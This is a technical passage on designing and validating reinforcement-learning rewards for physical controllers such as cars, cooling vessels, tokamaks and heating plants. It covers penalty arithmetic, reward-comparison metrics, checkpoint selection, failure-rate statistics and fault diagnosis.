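One reward for crossing a junction gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A successful crossing earns a total of 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1, so the success probability $p$ at which crossing and waiting break even is about 0.83. A car that crashes on one crossing in seven therefore earns more reward on average than one that waits. If a crossing is about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is one crash per 110 metres.

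The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix lists its crash return as −516, which omits the car's speed. The 1.02 km figure matches the correct value of about −2,342.) The researchers estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes about once in 2,000 km, or 2,000 times less often. A reward of 1 point per metre would need a crash penalty of 2 million to match even this driver.

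By the same calculation, the repaired vessel reward still penalizes runaways far too little. A good run scores 1,416, an idle run 0 and a runaway −300, so a controller scores higher on average than a shut-down plant even if 82% of its runs end in a runaway. Lowering the break-even runaway rate to 1 in 10,000 would require a penalty of about 14 million.

Training may weaken such a large penalty. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, warns about algorithms that clip rewards. In his example, a collision earns −1,000,000 and arriving earns +1, but clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 gives the two equal weight. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a step every five seconds, a penalty of 14 million 100 minutes into the run is worth about 0.0004 at the start. The driving calculations leave out discounting, so a designer should repeat them with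 the discount factor used in training, starting from the last moment when the controller could still prevent the accident. If no practical penalty gives an acceptable rate, the designer should impose the limit as a constraint instead.

Early in training, a large penalty can discourage the car from moving, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

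Some faults in a reward appear only when the designer compares sets of runs. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar weaknesses in a later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They cite 13 publications that add up the terms of a driving reward without giving safety priority, and nine that leave out comfort. At least seven of the papers they cite are also in the earlier review, so the evidence is only partly new. They found no framework for validating rewards apart from the eight checks, and they consider driving too complex for searching for unintended incentives by hand to be practical. That is a fair objection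 to the loophole check, but comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic. They did not apply the checks, so their review doesn't show whether newer rewards fail less often.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers find a reward's faults by training a controller and watching it, then adjust the reward. In a survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The paper studies the consequences in a small grid world where a simulated animal should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

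They trained controllers on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the number of hunger-free steps. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate produced rankings that hardly agreed, with Kendall's rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. This measure is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For 107 rewards written by experts, changing the algorithm gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward produced about 94,000 hunger-free steps out of 400,000 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$, but about 13,000 with $\gamma = 0.99$. These counts cover all of training, so they partly reflect how fast the controllers learned.

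Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it works well with one algorithm or set of settings but does worse than another reward across a wider range of them. They asked 30 experts to design a reward for the grid in an hour. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Their definition is broad, because someone who tries four rewards may well abandon one that suits some other algorithm.

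More seriously, 53% of participants submitted a reward under which even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in the hardest layout. This happened mainly because they scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best controller under this reward stays at the water and drinks forever.

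A rough calculation would have exposed the fault. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart and thirst returns about every ten steps. Ten steps of eating earn 10, the walk to the water loses 9, and the walk back earns 2.7 if thirst doesn't return on the way. The full cycle averages 0.13 per step. Staying at the water averages 0.17, because it earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the other.

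### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of runs into a single number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It is Kendall's rank correlation between a person's ranking of the runs and the reward's ranking:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only for the person. The original vessel reward has four pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so its coefficient is $(4-2)/6$, or 0.33. With the penalty of 1,500, the coefficient rises to 1.

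The coefficient weights every pair equally, which is a drawback for safety. In the researchers' example, a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The reward matches people's preferences on five of the six pairs, giving a coefficient of 0.67, but the reversed pair determines whether an unsafe car goes on the road. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, and a single reversal leaves the coefficient at 0.97. A designer should therefore also read the list of reversed pairs, and reject any reward that ranks a run that breaks a hard limit above one that doesn't.

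Rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the runs in each pair start from the same conditions. Otherwise, the difference in starting potential can reverse the ranking of a pair.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hunger-and-thirst grid. Participants picked the reward that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. With the coefficients, their average workload rating fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. The assumed expert ranking came from the same measure that determined the correct choice, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right.

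In a harder test, Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026). Everyone could see the return of each run, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Controllers trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. The second group's 20% average, with a standard error of 20 points, is what you would get if one person's reward always led to a landing on the pad and the other four never did. Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

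The number of runs needed depends on the task. In the small grid, 12 runs gave coefficients close to those from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to discard rewards for a racing game before training. They later found that they needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted which trained car would win a comparison clearly better than guessing. Their search had collected only 10 in each of four rounds, so the filter probably helped little. Twelve fully ranked runs contain 66 comparisons, so the two findings are closer than they seem. But a plant can go wrong in many more ways than a small grid, so it may need more runs.

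If a designer uses the coefficient to tune the reward, some runs should stay out of the tuning for a final check.

### Distances between rewards

A designer who already trusts one reward may want to know whether another is equivalent to it, for example when replacing a handwritten reward with a learned one. Comparing the raw numbers is misleading, because rescaling or potential-based shaping changes them without changing the best controller. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that removes these differences. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, the method converts both rewards to a standard form without shaping and then compares them over a set of transitions from one state to the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, the distance is

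$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC ignores a reward's scale, which can still affect training. It also ignores a constant added to every reward, which can change the best controller when episodes can end early. For the vessel, the EPIC distance between $-e^2$ and $100 - e^2$ is 0. Suppose passing 90 °C ends the run without a penalty. Under $-e^2$, a controller stuck far from the target gains by ending the run, while under $100 - e^2$ it gains by continuing. EPIC does not detect this difference unless the comparison includes the zero rewards that follow the end of an episode.

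A small EPIC distance limits how much return a controller can lose, but only in absolute terms. A maximum loss of 50 means little if the best and worst controllers' returns differ by 40. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC gives no general guarantee relative to this range, and proposes a family of distances that do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a STARC distance near 0 as nearly the same ranking of controllers, near 1 as the opposite ranking and near 0.5 as unrelated. If it is calculated with Euclidean distance, however, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, so a value of 0.71 doesn't indicate opposite rankings.

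Computing EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, so for a real plant the designer has to use a sample. Suppose the sample is a year of normal operation in which the vessel never passed 90 °C. The rewards $-e^2$ and $-\min(e^2, 100)$ are identical on all these records, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. But at 130 °C, the first gives −2,500 per step and the second −100. The capped reward therefore gives a controller much less incentive to limit a runaway, and the designer can't detect this from the records. The learned reward models that Fluri and colleagues studied have the same weakness.

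*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) measures the distance between learned rewards, using knowledge of how the system moves to avoid judging them far outside their training data. In its experiments, this distance reliably predicted how well controllers would perform. However, the method assumes that the system behaves much the same in service, so it cannot account for a fault, such as a sticking valve, that was absent from the comparison.

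A reward that differs greatly from a trusted one may still be good. In the racing study, Ma and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.18) between how closely a reward matched the expert-designed one and how well the car raced.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

Every check before training covers only the behaviour that someone included or that the data happened to contain. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any simplified reward reverses the order of some pair of controllers, so agreement on a list of runs may only mean that the list omits the reversed pairs. In the highway experiment by Pan and colleagues, a designer would probably have listed collisions, traffic jams and clumsy merging, but few would have thought to include cars that park on the ramp.

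Designers can add to the list using incident reports and the prompts from the hazard study. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest programs that generate dangerous traffic situations automatically. Training also produces runs that nobody would have listed, and designers can use them to check the next version of the reward.

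## Testing, selecting and correcting trained controllers

Training leaves an engineer with many controllers to choose from. The algorithm usually saves a copy of the network at regular intervals, called a *checkpoint*, and most teams repeat the training with several random seeds. Twenty checkpoints from each of five seeds make 100 candidates, all trained on the same reward. The team then has to pick one and show that it meets the criteria:

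1. Freeze each candidate, so that nothing in it changes during testing.
2. Switch off the random exploration used in training.
3. Run every candidate on a set of selection tests and record each evaluation criterion separately.
4. Choose a candidate by the criteria, not by its return.
5. Run the chosen candidate on fresh tests that played no part in the choice.

The fresh tests should come from the verification plan, which the reward's designers haven't seen.

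Many controllers rescale their inputs using running averages from training. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* froze these averages along with the network's weights. If the averages kept updating, the same thermometer reading could produce a different valve command an hour later.

Exploration noise can make a controller look worse or better than it is. A controller that holds the cooling vessel at 88 °C may exceed the 90 °C limit when training adds random valve movements, but stay below it without them. But if the valve tends to stick, the random movements may free it, and the noise-free controller may leave it stuck. Tests therefore have to use the version that will run on the machine. On the TCV tokamak, Tracey and colleagues sent the mean of the network's output distribution instead of a random sample from it.

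### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint is often not the best. In *OpenG2G*, Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated data centres that support the power grid by changing how many AI requests they process at once, which changes their power draw. Their main criterion adds up how far, and for how long, voltages stray more than 5% from nominal. On the smallest of three grids, the voltage penalty in training levelled off after about 1 million of 2 million steps, but the checkpoint with the fewest voltage violations on 50 test scenarios came at 1.44 million. Saving checkpoints and scoring them this way is a practical form of early stopping.

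The reward and the criterion also measure voltage differently. The criterion treats exceeding the permitted band by 10% of nominal voltage for 10 seconds the same as exceeding it by 1% for 100 seconds. The reward squares the excess, so it penalizes the short, large excursion ten times as heavily.

Chung and colleagues report results on four criteria separately. The table gives those for the largest grid, including the learned controller's spread across five training seeds.

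| Controller | Voltage violation | Output (million tokens per second) | Changes of setting per hour | Responses slower than the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 35.2 | 1.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple proportional rule | 29.7 | 1.20 | 21 | 0 |
| Learned | 10.6 ± 3.8 | 1.51 ± 0.44 | 30 ± 10 | 5.5 ± 2.1 |
| Model-based optimiser | 5.7 | 1.60 | 31 | 2.3 |

The learned controller cut voltage violations by almost two thirds compared with the proportional rule, but it missed its response-time target more often. If the data centre's contract allowed at most 3% of responses to be slow, the average learned controller would fail, and a single score that weighted both measures could fail to show this.

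These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chung and colleagues chose each checkpoint using the same 50 scenarios on which they report results. The scenarios also favour the model-based optimiser, because they include only cases in which it removed at least 70% of the voltage violation.

Choosing the best seed can distort a comparison of rewards. On the smallest grid, Chung and colleagues report a violation score of 1.28 with a voltage weight of 5,000 and 1.65 with a weight of 10,000, and suggest that too heavy a penalty makes the controller generalise less well. But the 1.28 appears to come from their best seed. Five seeds, presumably all trained with the weight of 5,000, averaged 1.62, almost the same as the score for 10,000.

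The more candidates a team compares, the more the winner's score depends on luck. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) narrowed 181 checkpoints from one training run of a robot controller to six finalists and tested each on 100 scenarios per task. The paper notes that its confidence intervals don't correct for this selection. If all six finalists had a true success rate of 90% on a task, the highest score among them would average about 94%.

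Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, kept checkpoint selection separate from final testing when they trained a humanoid robot to balance on one leg. They split 900 motions from a synthetic dataset into 720 for training, 90 for choosing a checkpoint and 90 for the final test. The chosen controller held a clean stance on 89 of the 90 test motions. With one failure in 90, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

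### How the criterion sets the verdict

Zhou and colleagues also tested eight published controllers, and none held a clean stance on any of the 90 motions. Most didn't simply fall over, and the strongest stayed upright by hopping or putting the raised foot down. Those controllers would have done much better if the criterion had been not falling.

The EAST tokamak controller shows the same effect within a single set of tests. Adishchev and colleagues ran one frozen checkpoint on 1,024 simulated scenarios and recorded whether the plasma reached the diverted shape and how long it stayed there.

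| Target plasma current | Reached the diverted shape | Held it for 0.1 s | Held it for 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 77% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues count a run as successful if it reaches the diverted shape at all, which gives a success rate of 86%. They conclude that everything below 300 kA is reliably reachable. That is fair if reaching the shape is enough, but for an operator who needs the plasma to last, about one run in four would fail even in this range.

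The overall percentages also depend on the mix of scenarios. The researchers spread their targets evenly over the permitted range, so the third row is more relevant to an operator who mostly wants 320 kA. They suspect that the machine can't reach some of the high-current targets without external heating. If so, a better reward wouldn't prevent those failures.

The simulation stops early if the plasma collapses or if an X-point is more than 20 cm from its target. Both count in the table as failures to hold the shape, but only a collapse would endanger a machine, so a safety case would need to count the two separately.

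The bonus for reaching the diverted shape has the side effect of making the plasma stretch too fast, which none of the four percentages shows. In three example runs, the plasma became diverted after about 0.2 seconds, when its elongation (the ratio of height to width) was already 1.8. The target at that moment was only about 1.3, because the targets rose steadily from a round plasma to their final values at 0.6 seconds. The bonus may not be the only cause, since Adishchev and colleagues also suggest that a smooth change to the diverted shape may need a stretched plasma. Retraining with a smaller bonus would help separate the two explanations. If the plasma still stretched early, the physics would be the more likely cause.

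### A tolerance of 5%

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, from November 2026, tested a single controller for a simulated plasma the size of ITER's, the large tokamak under construction in France. The controller adjusts plasma current, heating power and elongation to reach targets for the plasma's stored energy and safety factor. The safety factor describes how the magnetic field lines twist and is related to stability. A run passes if both quantities, averaged over the last 10 of its 200 seconds, are within 5% of their targets.

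The controller passed on 85 of 100 targets at a 5% tolerance, which the researchers call a convention. The result depends on that choice. At 10%, 93 would pass. In a separate test from 12 starting states, all 12 runs passed at 5%, but only six would pass at 4%. The safety factor ended 2% to 5% below its target in all 12 runs, a consistent bias that the pass count doesn't show.

The 15 misses show a mismatch between the reward, which measures errors in absolute units, and the criterion, which uses percentages. The reward falls to a tenth at an energy error of 200 megajoules (MJ) or a safety-factor error of 2.0, whatever the target. The table compares two of the targets the controller missed.

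| Target energy and safety factor | Reward lost to a 5% energy error | Reward lost to a 5% safety-factor error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 MJ and 3.10 | 15% | 11% | Energy 2.5% low, safety factor 15% high |
| 159 MJ and 5.39 | 6% | 20% | Energy 13% low, safety factor 1.7% high |

At the high-energy target, the reward penalizes a given percentage error more in the energy than in the safety factor, and the controller kept the energy close to its target but let the safety factor drift. At the low-energy target, the reward penalizes the safety-factor error more, and the controller kept the safety factor close but let the energy drift. Dividing each error by its target in the reward would make the penalty for a 5% error the same for both quantities at every target, in line with the evaluation criterion.

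It would not fix every miss. In 12 of the 15 misses, heating power ended at its maximum, so reaching both targets may have been impossible under the disturbances in the test. The other three runs missed the safety factor target by only 5% to 6% and had heating power to spare, so those misses look more like faults of the controller.

### Biased sensors and a changed plant

The same study added a constant error to the energy measurement halfway through a run. The controller brought the measured energy back to within 5% of its 270 MJ target every time, but the true energy is the measured value minus the added error.

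| Error added to the measurement | Measured energy at the end | True energy at the end | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ | 18% high |
| −25 MJ | 271 MJ | 296 MJ | 10% high |
| +25 MJ | 273 MJ | 248 MJ | 8% low |
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ | 17% low |

All four runs pass on measured energy and fail on true energy. The test serves its purpose of showing that the controller responds to its measurements instead of repeating memorised commands, but it doesn't show that the controller can cope with a bad sensor. No controller can correct a constant sensor error without some other information, such as a second sensor. In the cooling vessel, even a perfect controller would hold the contents at 83 °C if the thermometer read 3 °C low. A simulator test should therefore apply the safety limits to the true values.

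The researchers also ran the controller on two altered plants, changing the model of heat loss, the density and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.3% on one and 4.3% on the other, compared with 3.2% on the original, although the targets differed. These results are encouraging, but the typical error doesn't show how many targets passed. If every target were off by 5.3%, none would pass, but if nine in ten were exact and the tenth were off by 17%, the typical error would be about the same and 90% would pass. Engineers should use the same criterion on the altered plant as on the original.

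### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller fails on a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Zero failures in $n$ runs therefore bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

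A failure during the tests doesn't have to end the attempt, but it raises the number of runs needed. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) uses the standard calculation for this, the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, it gives these figures:

| Failures observed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

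The team has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 runs but extends the test to 4,700 if it sees one failure. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of test runs by only about 4.6, while showing a failure rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) needed 145,087 runs to show, with 99.9999% confidence, that each of two criteria fails at most once in 10,000 runs. Testing one criterion alone would have taken about 138,000 runs.

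Selecting the controller with the best test results is riskier than these small corrections suggest because, as in a search over rewards, that controller may only have been lucky. If 20 controllers each fail on 1% of runs and get 100 tests each, about seven will pass every test, and the chance that at least one does is 99.99%. If the chosen controller then got 300 new tests, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

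Selection tests are still useful when the candidates differ. If ten of the 20 fail on 1% of runs and ten on 0.1%, choosing at random among those with no failures in testing gives a 71% chance of picking one of the better ten, compared with 50% without testing.

Instead of running fresh tests after selection, a team can increase the number of runs per candidate to account for the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each needs about 6,000 runs without a failure, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. That makes 120,000 runs in total, so a short selection round followed by 3,000 fresh runs of one controller requires far fewer. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a guarantee of this kind, which stays valid after a controller is selected. The guarantee covers each criterion individually,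 not all of them jointly.

All these bounds apply only to the conditions that the tests sample. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* generates its test scenarios from a model learned from recorded data, so its guarantee is about that model's predictions. If the vessel's simulator never produces cooling water above 25 °C, even a million runs without a failure provide no evidence of how the controller would behave when a heatwave pushes the water above that temperature.

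### Searching for rare failures

Showing that a controller fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which may be impossible with a slow simulator. Rare-event search finds more failures per run.

One method, *importance sampling*, tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then adjusts the estimated failure rate to compensate. Suppose the vessel overheats only when the cooling water is warm. The water is warm on 1% of runs, and the vessel overheats on 1% of those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure. If the team makes the water warm on half of the runs, it can expect 50 failures. Warm water is then 50 times more common than in ordinary runs, so each failure counts as 1/50, and the estimated rate is again 1 in 10,000.

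*Splitting* breaks a rare failure into more common stages. The team sets thresholds at 84, 86, 88 and 90 °C. It makes 1,000 runs and saves the plant's state whenever a run first reaches 84 °C. It then starts 1,000 runs from those saved states, with new random disturbances, counts how many reach 86 °C, and repeats the process for 88 and 90 °C. If a tenth of the runs pass each stage, the failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 4,000 partial runs, the estimate would typically be off by about 20% if the restarted runs were independent. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. Splitting works only for failures that build up gradually, so it could miss a sensor fault that suddenly sends the vessel from 80 °C to a runaway.

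A team can also use an optimisation program to search for the starting conditions and disturbances that bring the controller closest to a limit. This is often the fastest way to find a failure, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the controller is safe. The team can use any failures it finds to improve the simulator's range of conditions and to retrain the controller.

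### Better in simulation, worse on the plant

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The controller switches a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that make heat and electricity. The table compares it with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the real plant.

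| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from the required temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time per start (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
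| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The learned controller performed better than the other controller on every measure except running time in simulation, but worse on every measure except CO₂ on the plant. The running time in simulation is a small ranking mismatch, because the controller with the higher reward wore out the equipment faster, although its running time still met the manufacturer's minimum of 3 hours.

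On the plant, the total reward favoured the rule-based controller, as did most of the criteria, so the reward's ranking can't explain the reversal. Per day, the rule-based controller's losses were about 1.5 times as large on the plant as in simulation, while the learned controller's were more than six times as large, which suggests that the larger problem was the simulator. Its developers had fitted it to plant data, and it predicted gas and electricity use over two days to within 5% and 6%. But several of the fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the fit was compensating for something missing from the model. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test covered only three days, with different starting temperatures.

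Lademann and colleagues also found that, in both settings, the controller switched the heat store back and forth and never used the second heat-and-power unit, so it didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. They attribute this fault to the reward weights, the discount factor and the lack of price and demand forecasts. With a decision every three minutes, a discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of five hours, and a horizon of a full day would require about 0.998.

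The plant had a safeguard that switched back to rule-based control if the temperature left its safe range. A team should also report how often the safeguard acted, as it should for a safety filter.

### A fault that no reward could fix

A controller trained by Tracey and colleagues held the plasma current slightly off its target throughout a run. The reward already penalized this error at every step, but the controller couldn't remove it because its network used only present measurements and had no record of past errors.

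The vessel can have the same problem. Suppose the controller opens the valve to 40%, plus 5 percentage points for each degree above 80 °C. If the cooling water is warmer than usual and the vessel needs an opening of 45%, the temperature settles at 81 °C. A PID controller avoids this because it also responds to accumulated error, which keeps growing until the valve has opened far enough to bring the temperature back to 80 °C.

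Tracey and colleagues gave the network one more input, the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, with three random seeds for each version, this considerably reduced the bias. Errors in the plasma's shape were slightly higher but comparable. They didn't use a network with its own memory because they thought such a network would be more likely to adapt to quirks of the simulator.

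An average works a little differently from an accumulated error. If the vessel's controller also adds 45 points per degree of average error, the temperature settles at 80.1 °C. Responding that strongly to the present error would make the valve follow every fluctuation in the thermometer reading, but averaging mostly cancels these fluctuations. The average reduces the bias but does not quite remove it, and after a long run it hardly responds to new errors. Tracey and colleagues mention an average that gradually gives less weight to old errors, which would be more suitable for a plant that runs for months.

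### Finding the fault

When a controller fails its tests, the team can compare it with one that behaves acceptably, such as the existing PID controller:

1. Compute the average return of both controllers over many runs in the simulator, using the training reward and discount factor. If the failing controller earns more, the reward is at fault. A single pair of runs isn't enough, because a reward can score every failure badly and still favour a controller that fails occasionally.
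2. If the acceptable controller earns more, retrain with extra inputs, such as the simulator's exact state. If the problem disappears, the controller lacked information.
3. If extra inputs don't help, start training from a network that imitates the acceptable controller. If the result is good and stays good, the earlier training had failed to find it, and the optimiser is at fault.
4. If the controller passes in the simulator but fails on the machine, feed the machine's recorded commands into the simulator. If the simulated plant responds differently, the simulator needs work.

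The team should change one thing at a time and train with several random seeds after each change. A retrained network is a new controller, so the team should repeat the whole procedure, with fresh tests at the end.

| Symptom | Fault in | Likely cause | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High return, but occasional breaches of a hard limit | Reward | Gains on other steps outweigh rare breaches | A constraint or a safety filter |
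| Accuracy stops improving short of the tolerance | Reward | The reward is too wide | A second round of training with a narrower reward |
| One quantity is accurate and another drifts, depending on the target | Reward | The error scales differ from those in the criterion | Scale each error as the criterion does |
| Poor tracking around an event that earns a bonus | Reward | The bonus outweighs the other terms | A smaller bonus |
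| A steady error in the same direction | Inputs | No record of past errors | Add an average or accumulated error |
| No preparation for predictable changes | Inputs, or the discount factor in the reward | Missing forecasts, or a short horizon | Add forecasts, then lengthen the horizon |
| Training never finds a behaviour that would earn a high return | Optimiser | Too little guidance far from the target | Start with a wide reward or an existing controller |
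| Large differences between seeds | Optimiser | Training settles on different solutions | More seeds, and selection by the criteria |
| Return and criteria both good in simulation and both poor on the plant | Simulator | The real plant responds differently | Refit the simulator to plant data and vary its conditions more |
| Actuators at their limits while an error remains | Plant or targets | The target may be out of reach | Check with a conventional optimiser, then change the target or the equipment |
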